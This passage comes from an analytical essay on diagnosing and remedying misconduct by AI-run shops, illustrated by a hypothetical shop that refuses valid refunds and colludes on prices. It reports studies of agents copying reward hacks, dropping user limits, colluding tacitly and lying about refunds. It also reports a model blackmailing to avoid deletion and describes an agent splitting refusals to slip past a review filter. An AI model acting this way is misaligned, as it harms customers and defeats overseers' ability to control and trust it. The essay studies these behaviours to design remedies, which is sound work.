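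The remedies also reduced the business score by similar amounts. In the consultancy, the score fell by 0.550 with a single agent and by 0.575 with the newer model. In the news task, it fell by 0.087 and 0.141 respectively. Some of that loss is the value of the misconduct to the client. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between tasks. A repair that works for a lone agent may fail in a team, so a court should ask for tests of the team too.

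Reorganising the agents has much less effect. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in flat, hierarchical and other arrangements, and the arrangement had little effect on ethics. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar result for quality of work. Teams of agents built poor computer games whether they organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive.

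### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some misconduct starts with one agent and spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could pass only by cheating, with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, so honest agents failed the test or reported it.

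Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled the submissions the system had accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

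Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender. That reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied a cheat they could see had been punished.

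The company's own rules can lead an agent to cheat even when it has no other agent to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without being told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

#### Removing the offender

Replacing the agent that started the misconduct is unlikely to be enough to stop it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tracked cheating along chains of agents, each of which saw the previous agent's work. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original offender had left. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it increased as the code acquired more persuasive comments justifying the cheat.

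Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth. Let *k* be the number of earlier solutions an agent sees, *θ* the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it solves the task when none is. While cheats are rare, their share of the accepted work is multiplied at each step by roughly

*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

If an agent sees five solutions, copies a lone cheat 10% of the time and solves 40% of tasks honestly, *R* is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, and the share of cheats grows by a quarter at each step. Removing one offender lowers the share but leaves *R* at 1.25, so cheating can spread again from any remaining copy. If the agents could solve 80% honestly, *R* would be 0.625 and cheating would die out. An owner can therefore reduce cheating by setting targets that agents can meet honestly. If 3% of Larkfield's sales lead to valid refund claims, agents ordered to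 keep refunds below 1% can obey only by refusing some valid claims.

A replacement agent inherits the old agent's records, so Larkfield's owner should also correct any wrongful refusals marked as resolved in those records and restart the other agents that have seen these entries. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that began with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid did not test deleting a rejected cheat from the record. An owner who deletes one should keep a sealed copy for investigators.

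Switching to a different model may stop cheating from spreading altogether. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats in up to 85% of its attempts. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt, but in one version of the tests it cheated in nearly 30% of the cases where that attempt failed and it had to retry.

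It is unclear how strongly misconduct spreads outside such experiments. Both studies used programming tasks, and when Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which agents used a message board to share ideas for cheating. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged their cheating more than it caused it.

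### Carrying the limits into every task

The obvious fix at Larkfield is to attach the owner's condition about valid claims to every task the manager delegates. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a formal version, in which each delegation includes its constraints as signed records and the system checks them before any critical action.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on 600 office tasks. In each task the user reserved some actions, for example by asking the agents to prepare payments but not issue them. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, while teams with supervisors did so in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one layer of supervision to 19.8% with three. Structure mattered more here than in the consultancy, perhaps because these users had stated an explicit limit that a supervisor could leave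 out. In more than 70% of the cases where the limit was lost, it was lost the first time one agent passed the task to another.

The researchers compared two defences. In the first, each agent passed its permissions down the chain and could narrow them but not widen them. This stopped every reserved action, but it cut the share of tasks the teams completed by up to 36.3 percentage points, because agents could not foresee what later work would require and passed on too little authority. In the second, a separate component kept the user's original request and checked every action against it. This reduced reserved actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

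At Larkfield, such a component would compare each closed claim with what the owner originally wrote, whatever the manager had told the customer-service agent. It can only enforce limits that the owner stated, so it would not have protected the bank's borrowers, because the bank never ruled out targeting them. It would also approve the refusals at Larkfield if the owner had ordered them.

Using cheaper models as workers can make it more dangerous when a lead agent fails to pass on the user's limits. Supervised teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when Sol led teams of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol often failed to pass on the limits in both cases, but Sol workers usually avoided the reserved actions anyway.

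### Giving one agent the whole problem

An agent working alone can't lose a constraint in a handoff to another agent. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups on other models 17–36%, whereas one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) also finds that a single agent often does better than several on tasks with tightly connected parts.

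A refund decision is that kind of task, because the complaint, the order and the policy all affect one payment. A whole company may be too much for one agent, but other agents could still collect information for the one that decides. The deciding agent would need to see the owner's request and the evidence directly, unlike the consultancy's report writer, which depended on what its colleagues chose to send.

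### Objections, reviewers and separate teams

A company could also require work to stop until somebody answers an objection. Nobody has tested this in an AI-run company, but Vaid's results suggest that timing matters. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, but 82% copied one that it had already accepted. In a separate experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An objection at Larkfield should therefore pause the refusal of a claim before the system records the claim as closed.

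The rule also depends on agents being willing to object. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group whose initial majority is wrong. In their model, discussion can overturn that majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*), where *γ* is the net rate at which they move towards the right answer and *a* is the rate at which they adopt a stated answer. If *γ* were 0.2 and *a* 0.3, the limit would be 40%. More discussion is not always safer. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of identical agents approved of breaking moral norms more readily after discussion than the same model did alone.

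Adding a reviewer is the simplest remedy, but Shen and colleagues report, without giving figures, that simple review did not close the ethics gap. In their transcripts, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own, which may explain the result. Hu and colleagues had more success with agents whose only job was to accept or reject code. These agents blocked most cheats, although they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these agents let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic test. Larkfield's reviewer should therefore see the buyer's complaint and the refund policy, but not the first agent's verdict.

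Making agents answerable for what they delegate has had mixed results. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested one such measure, accountability tracing, on pairs of agents that received harmful requests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of requests that the first agent passed on with the harmful intent intact fell from 65.3% to 6.1%. With GPT-5, however, the share that the second agent carried out in full rose from 36.7% to 53.1%. An owner would have to test such a measure with the model the company uses.

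Separating teams could keep misconduct from spreading. Larkfield could give refunds to agents that never see the sales targets or the pricing agent's records. The 2% cheating rate among agents without a cheating neighbour indirectly supports separation, but no study has tested it in a company. Each boundary between teams also adds a handoff where a constraint can get lost. Two teams on the same model may also make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A team that checks refunds should preferably run on a different model from the team that decides them.

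All these changes depend on the owner, who may prefer the team as it is. Shen and colleagues' teams earned higher business scores partly because they behaved worse. When the researchers told agents to ignore ethics in the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients whose lives were at risk, while teams were more willing to put cost first. A single agent can therefore offer some protection against an owner who wants misconduct, as well as against misconduct caused by a team's structure, but such an owner has good reason to use a team instead.

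## Changing the market in which AI-run companies meet

Reorganising Larkfield's agents is unlikely to bring the kettle's price back to $40, because three of the four agents charging $46 belong to other shops. A regulator or an online marketplace can change the conditions under which all four compete, but it first needs to know why the price stays at $46 when no owner has asked for that.

### How agents collude without orders

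Suppose for simplicity that Larkfield has only one rival. Each shop pays $36 for the kettle and sets its price every morning, and buyers choose the cheaper shop.

| Prices | Larkfield sells | Larkfield's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $46 | 30 kettles | $300 |
| Larkfield charges $45, its rival $46 | 60 kettles | $540 |
| Both charge $40 | 35 kettles | $140 |

On any one day, Larkfield earns $240 more by undercutting. But if the rival sees the cut and charges $40 from the next morning, Larkfield has to match that price and earns $160 a day less than if both had stayed at $46. After two days, it has lost more than it gained from the cut. The rival faces the same choice, so both shops can stay at $46 without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion.

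It works only if the shops expect to meet again. Let *δ* be the chance that they will still be competing the next day, and suppose that one cut leads to $40 prices for good. Staying at $46 then pays at least as well as undercutting if

300 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 540 + 140*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

The left side is the expected total profit from staying at $46, and the right side is the profit from one day of extra sales followed by competition. The condition holds when *δ* is at least 0.6, and *δ* is close to 1 for two established shops. If four shops shared the same customers, each would earn $150 a day at $46 and $70 at $40, while a shop that undercut the others could still earn $540 for a day. The threshold would rise to about 0.83, so collusion among four shops is easier to break.

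Fast reactions also help keep the price high. If the rival took 30 days to notice the cut, Larkfield would gain $7,200 by undercutting, and prices would have to stay at $40 for 45 days to cancel that gain. A pricing agent can check a rival's website every few minutes.

Human cartels depend on similar conditions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list several: a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, visible behaviour, clear gains for every member, barriers that keep newcomers out, and a way to catch and punish members who cheat. AI-run shops may meet most of these conditions, though the barriers to newcomers should be lower where a shop needs few staff.

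An agent can learn this from experience. It can cut its price, see its profit fall when the rival follows, and make a note to avoid price wars. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested wrote plans like this. Collusion is even easier when agents can message each other, as the cartels in the vending simulation showed.

### A written ban and an enforced one

The simplest response is to ban collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared an unenforced ban that agents could read with rules that a program enforced.

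The researchers used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two companies each made two products. An agent ran each company, with instructions to maximise long-run profit, and could not message its rival. Before each round, it saw its own notes and the quantities, prices, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds. Agents in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each company concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

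The researchers ran the market under three regimes. One had no rule against collusion. In another, the agents' prompts banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production. The prompts also warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but agents that ignored the ban faced no penalty.

Under the enforced regime, a program looked for four signs of collusion in the public results:

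- companies changing their output together
- companies' outputs staying unusually close
- one company dominating a product
- a company specialising in one product

A second program then issued a warning, followed if necessary by fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. A company could regain good standing by spreading its output across both products for a few rounds. Each agent could read its own status and its rival's.

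The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with itself, and three paired two different models. Each pairing was run 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

The researchers scored each run by measuring how much each company specialised and how concentrated each product's output was. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the companies' market shares, so an equal split between two companies gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. They then compared both measures with their levels under competition and assigned the run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

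| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If it had made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would have been 2 in 64, or about 3%. The written ban had no reliable effect. With two Grok-4 Fast agents, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini agents, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. A written rule may work better with newer models, because these models are smaller and older than the ones that now run shops, and Opus 5.5 declined to collude in the vending simulation without any ban.

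The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. As with penalties on owners, the expected fine has to exceed the gain, and the lowest fine may be too small for that. In the kettle example, collusion raises Larkfield's profit from $140 a day to $300. Even if detection were certain, a fine of 35% of profit would leave it with $195 a day, more than it would earn by competing. A fine of 75% would leave it with $75, which is less than it would earn by competing.

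#### What the experiment leaves open

The biggest weakness is that the program penalised companies on the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion. An agent could improve its score by making a little more of the second product, even if customers paid no less. The limits also let companies specialise more than they would if they acted independently. With the production costs in the study's sample prompt ($40 for one product and $50 for the other) and a rival whose costs are the reverse, the cheaper producer of each product would make about 64% of the total output of that product under independent competition. The concentration limit for regaining good standing was 0.65, which allows a share of about 77%.

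Average profit was 16% lower under enforcement than with no rule, which suggests some of the change was real. However, fines may account for part of the drop, and the reported results don't include prices, so it is unclear how much customers gained.

It is also unclear how much the fines themselves contributed. Agents under enforcement read notices every round advising them to diversify, which is more specific than the written ban. None of the three regimes used those notices without fines.

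Real markets are harder to police than the simulated one, which had two companies with fixed identities, no newcomers, no private messages and complete public records of what each company produced. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and recommend tests with three or more companies that can communicate.

### Which tools need a culprit

Idowu and colleagues adapt five kinds of tool used against human cartels, including penalties, to AI agents. Their paper is a survey with proposals, so it cannot show how well the whole set would work. The table adds whether each tool requires someone to identify a culprit.

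| Tool | Version for AI agents | Needs a culprit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, loss of tools or messaging, exclusion from the market | Yes |
| Leniency | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Yes, because the others must face a penalty |
| Monitoring | Logs, statistical checks, random audits | Only if punishment follows |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed data, new sellers | No |
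| Governance | Documentation, independent oversight, trials before launch, emergency shutdown | Mostly not |

Penalties that require a culprit have a serious drawback when collusion is tacit. If four shops gradually raise their prices to $46 by watching one another, none is clearly the ringleader. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could alter a penalised model by 1% and release it as a new one with a clean record. A marketplace can partly avoid this by penalising the shop's account instead of the model, provided the owner can't open another account.

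Leniency for companies that confess has broken up large human cartels. The truck maker MAN revealed one to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. But an AI agent may have nothing to confess if it has learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to reward a price cut instead of a confession. The marketplace promises to compensate the first seller that undercuts the others for the revenue it loses if they retaliate.

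In the two-shop example, Larkfield could then earn $540 on the first day and at least $300 a day afterwards, so it would always do better by undercutting. Its rival would have the same promise, and the price should fall without the marketplace paying anything. The danger is that the two shops take turns undercutting and retaliating to collect the money.

Monitoring can detect suspicious prices without showing what caused them. For example, four shops may raise the price of a kettle at the same time because their supplier charged them more. Audits can help to distinguish this from collusion by replaying a period with the agents' messages removed, a method similar to the counterfactual tests.

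#### Changing the rules for everyone

Changing a market affects innocent and guilty sellers alike. In sealed-bid auctions, a cartel member can undercut the others before they find out. European regulators got container shipping companies to stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate. In France, three mobile operators had been holding back cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to compete.

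Some of these measures don't work well for online shops. A marketplace can hide sellers' sales figures and future prices from their rivals, but not the current price of a kettle, because customers need to see it. It could limit each shop to one price change a week, so that Larkfield might keep the extra sales from a price cut for seven days and gain $1,680. The limit would also delay honest price cuts.

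Closing one channel for arranging prices can also lead agents to use another. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. An AI judge gave high scores for illegality in 19% to 75% of games, depending on the model. When sellers could no longer message one another, some arranged prices with buyers instead. One seller, running on Claude Opus 4, confirmed such an arrangement six times. The judge may have been too strict, since a price agreed between a buyer and a seller is an ordinary sale in most markets, but the agents had found a way to bypass the auction's competition.

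Idowu and colleagues also recommend a mixture of models, arguing that copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy. They cite an experiment by Keppo and others in which greater diversity and more agents reduced collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no benefit from diversity. Without any rule, their mixed pairs had an average tier of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for single-model pairs. Requiring Larkfield and its rivals to use different models therefore might not reduce collusion.

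### The RealPage settlement

American courts have already approved a remedy of this kind for apartment rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the software used competing landlords' private data, including signed leases and occupancy forecasts, and pushed their rents in the same direction. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

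The federal settlement leaves RealPage in business but limits the information its software can use. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. The settlement also bars existing models from distinguishing areas smaller than a state, and bars future models from using private data to distinguish areas smaller than the country.

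RealPage must also change features that favoured higher rents. The Department alleged that the software never recommended a rent below a certain floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. Under the settlement, it must allow equal movement in both directions, within limits each landlord sets. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or host discussions of their pricing strategies. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the Department can end it after four.

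*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval of the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May. The settlement tries to prevent a repeat of the conduct, but RealPage paid no damages under it and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. Renters sought compensation in a separate class action, in which a Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

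The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, questioned the federal settlement before the judge approved it. It argued that even with limits on data, RealPage could still give competing landlords a common rule for setting prices. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each could then raise rents by 10%, fairly confident that the others had received similar advice, and nobody would have used private data. The Institute asked the Department to keep watching rents and to reopen the case if they stayed too high.

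This objection matters even more for AI-run companies, because thousands of shops may use one model. They could share its pricing tendencies without sharing any data. A rule that covers only private data would not change those tendencies.

The Justice Department has also used its cases against landlords to extend the data limits to other software. Under a settlement it proposed in July 2026, the landlord Willow Bridge would have to either obtain a certificate that any outside pricing product complies with the limits or accept a monitor. A marketplace could ask AI-run shops for similar certificates, but someone would first have to develop a reliable test for pricing agents.

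### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

Several states have gone beyond individual settlements. The table is based on summaries by two law firms, Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026).

| State | What the law restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Shared pricing algorithms in any market, if they form part of a conspiracy or someone coerces others to follow them | In force since January 1, 2026 |
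| Connecticut | Software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Landlords who follow recommendations from coordinating software; companies that help landlords avoid competing | A court has stopped the attorney general from enforcing the landlord provision; the other provision is in force |
| New Jersey | Landlords who pay for coordinating services; those who help landlords coordinate rents | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |

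Only California's law could apply to kettles. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. That might describe a pricing agent that Larkfield and its rivals all rent from one platform. But the shops break the law only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the statute may therefore add little to existing law in practice, though it is meant to help plaintiffs get a conspiracy claim past the first stage of a lawsuit.

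Larkfield's agent exchanged messages with its rivals and agreed on $46, so a prosecutor can point to an agreement. If the four agents had only watched one another's prices, the case would be much weaker. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* explains that when algorithms only react to competitors' prices, plaintiffs often struggle to bring a claim without an actual agreement.

New York tried to cover more cases, but on September 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked enforcement of the provision on landlords on First Amendment grounds. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) explains that the court treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. This one probably did not, because it did not distinguish between public and private data.

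The judge called the decision a "close call", and it is not final. New York's attorney general asked the court to reconsider in October, and RealPage opposed the request (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The ruling doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing under the provision.

If states restrict only private data, they will miss the kind of collusion seen in the experiments. The agents tested by Fish and colleagues and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues needed only information that every company in the market could see. It is also unclear whether the New York court's reasoning would protect an agent that sets the price itself instead of recommending one.

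### Misconduct that needs no rival

Some structural remedies work against collusion whatever its cause. In the two-shop example, the threshold for *δ* depends on the profits available and is the same whether the owner or the model wants the high price. If a marketplace closes the message channel, an owner who wants a cartel can still phone the rivals. But the cartel's members would still be tempted to undercut each other, and a new competitor would make the cartel harder to hold together. This is evidence against the claim that restructuring corrects only multi-agent dynamics.

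The same measures do little about Larkfield's refunds. An owner can order the agents to refuse valid claims without involving other shops. A model can also cheat without competitors, as Opus 4.6 did when it lied about refunds while running a vending machine alone. Stronger competition could even increase the pressure to refuse refunds. At a kettle price of $46, refusing a $50 refund is worth about 17% of a day's profit from kettles, but at $40 it is worth about 36%. Competition would help more if buyers could see each shop's refund record before ordering, because shops would then lose sales by refusing valid claims.

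Supporters of enforced rules can reply that penalties change what owners and agents choose as well as how companies interact. In the Cournot experiment, the models and their profit goal stayed the same, yet the agents behaved differently once collusion cost them money. A marketplace could punish wrongful refusals with the same sequence of warnings, fines and suspensions, which would give owners a reason to rewrite their instructions or switch models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest training models on the record of violations and penalties, so that enforcement in the market could eventually change the agents' dispositions.

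This reply is convincing for misconduct that the marketplace can observe. A program can compare prices, but judging a refused refund requires knowing whether the kettle arrived broken or the buyer dropped it. The marketplace would need photographs, delivery records and someone to hear appeals. It could not rely on the shop's account, because an agent that invents reasons to refuse a customer may give the marketplace the same reasons.

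## What happens when the remedy is aimed at the wrong cause

If a marketplace believes a false account of why Larkfield refused refunds, it may penalise the wrong party. Customers then keep losing money, and everyone else may assume somebody has dealt with the problem. The table shows how people would probably discover each mistake if the refusals had only one cause.

| Actual cause | Sanction the owner | Retrain or replace the model | Restructure the company or market |
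|---|---|---|---|
| Owner instruction | Fits | Refusals return once the owner rewords the order or finds a more obedient model | Refusals continue whichever agent handles claims |
| Agent misalignment | Refusals return under a new owner and appear in unrelated shops | Fits | An agent working alone still refuses |
| Multi-agent dynamics | The kettle stays at $46 in the rival shops, and Larkfield's price drifts back up | The new model passes tests alone, but the misconduct returns in a group | Fits |

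### The six mismatches

Suppose Larkfield's owner told the model to refuse refunds, but a regulator persuades the developer to retrain it. The owner works around the retraining, and Larkfield's customers keep losing money. The developer pays for training that no other shop needed, and every other shop bears the risk of a faulty new version. The model can still get excellent test results, because it pays refunds when nobody tells it not to. The best clue that retraining is the wrong remedy is that other shops using the model never refused an unusual number of claims.

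Reorganising the agents would not stop this owner either. One agent can follow an order to refuse refunds as easily as three can, and a reviewer that answers to the same owner will approve the refusals. Larkfield could then assure customers that a second agent checks every claim. Changing the rules for the whole marketplace instead would also burden honest sellers. A reviewer that almost never overturns a refusal is a warning sign, but the refusals might be justified, so someone has to check a sample against the evidence.

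If the model is the reason a shop's agents refuse valid refund claims, a fine may punish an owner who told them to pay every one. That owner might switch models, but might also sell the shop, and the refusals would continue under the buyer. The public would think a dishonest shopkeeper had gone, while the model went on refusing refunds at other shops. Regulators can identify the model as the cause when complaints come from shops that have only the model in common, but not if they treat each shop as a separate case.

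If Larkfield gave all refund decisions to one agent, that agent would still have the same disposition to refuse refunds. The company would also lose whatever the other agents contributed. The owner, believing that the approval loop had caused the refusals, would have no reason to warn the developer. Testing the remaining agent on its own should reveal this mistake quickly.

Fining Larkfield over the kettle price could be the opposite mistake. If four pricing agents keep the price at $46 by responding to one another, the fine punishes one owner for a price that all four shops produced. A successful prosecution might look like the end of a cartel, but customers of the other three shops would still pay too much.

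A developer that retrains a model to correct a fault in the group may then test the model alone, where it behaved acceptably even before the retraining. A clean result therefore doesn't show whether the retraining fixed the fault, and the developer and its other customers have paid for a change they may not have needed. Changing the model can still help with a group fault, though. In the simulated consultancy, switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 removed most of the ethical decline that came with teamwork.

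A missed cause is harder to notice when the remedy partly works than when it fails. In the earlier example with two causes, changing the instruction alone cut refusals from 60% of valid claims to 20%. A regulator who saw that improvement might close the case with one valid claim in five still unpaid.

### Repairs that miss the records

None of the three remedies is designed to correct a faulty record. Such records matter most for agents that learn on the job by saving notes, rules and procedures for later use. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) advise tracing the earlier change to an agent's memory before blaming the model or choosing a repair. If Larkfield's agent once noted that buyers must report a broken kettle within a day, both a retrained model and a replacement would inherit that note.

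Chen and colleagues also distinguish between stopping an event and repairing its cause. Blocking one improper refusal does not remove the note that caused it, and the agent may already have copied that note into a summary or a rule for other agents. The survey found little research on whether repairs reach such copies or last once an agent starts learning again.

Logs can strongly suggest the wrong cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a log-based diagnosis identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases where the actual cause was stored records. They call this the Misattribution Gap.

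*StateWise* (2026) tested the effect of memory records by changing one record in each of 150 cases and leaving everything else the same. The false records made agents worse at their tasks and led to unsafe actions. Deleting them reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed, whereas replacing them with verified information eliminated the unsafe actions. Larkfield's owner should therefore correct the refund policy rather than wipe the agent's memory, because the agent would have to guess without a policy.

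Agents can misdiagnose their own failures. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examined the lessons that agents running on Qwen3.5-27B had saved after failed tasks. In two settings, 46.5% and 53.2% of the lessons overlooked a relevant cause or substituted an unrelated or unsupported one. In 41.3% and 34.0%, the agent recorded something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. These were ordinary failures rather than misconduct, but an agent that misreads why it lost a sale could save a harmful rule in the same way.

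A repair can also work without a correct diagnosis. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes Recuris, a system that assigns each failure to the component where a repair is most likely to help. Its designers call this a decision about repair rather than a claim about the cause. Likewise, if adding a human reviewer stops Larkfield's refusals, the owner has found a useful remedy but not shown that a lack of review caused the refusals.

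### How people divide the blame

Judges, regulators and customers also have intuitions about who causes harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which people in the UK and the US read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

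In the first experiment, a user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose hacking by itself. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. Their blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. The second experiment repeated this story with new participants and added two more stories.

| Who chose what | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
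|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

A user who set a goal without specifying a method received almost the same rating as one who had not set the goal. This is worrying when an owner demands profit and asks no questions, because observers may treat that owner as little more than a bystander.

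Participants' blame ratings also differed from their own estimates of what would have prevented the harm. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought removing either the user or the AI would have made about the same difference, yet they rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. That may be fair as a moral judgement, but a regulator who used blame as a guide to prevention would overlook a remedy aimed at the AI that might work equally well.

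The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a person. When the AI told the person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants gave the person a causal rating above 92, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had made the same choice. When the instruction specified hacking, participants rated the human as the greater cause whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

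The fourth experiment added a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both cases. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed the AI's. The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The causal rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done nothing different.

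Larkfield's owner could therefore benefit from describing each agent separately and emphasizing what the developer neglected, while the developer would do better to quote the owner's orders. Participants read a short invented story in which the facts were certain, so a judge with weeks to examine evidence may be less easily swayed. Still, an investigator should write down what each counterfactual test would show before hearing either side describe the company.

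Experts can also misread alarming behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on finding out why a model did something harmful, lists ten cases in which closer investigation found a less sinister explanation. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals, the rate fell to 18%. A developer that only deleted the instruction would therefore prevent most of the blackmail but not all of it.

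According to the essay, if a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough, but a model that is trying to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter. At Larkfield, a rule that sends refusals above $40 to a person would catch an honest mistake over a $50 refund, but a scheming agent might split it into two $25 refusals.

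### Who benefits from each explanation

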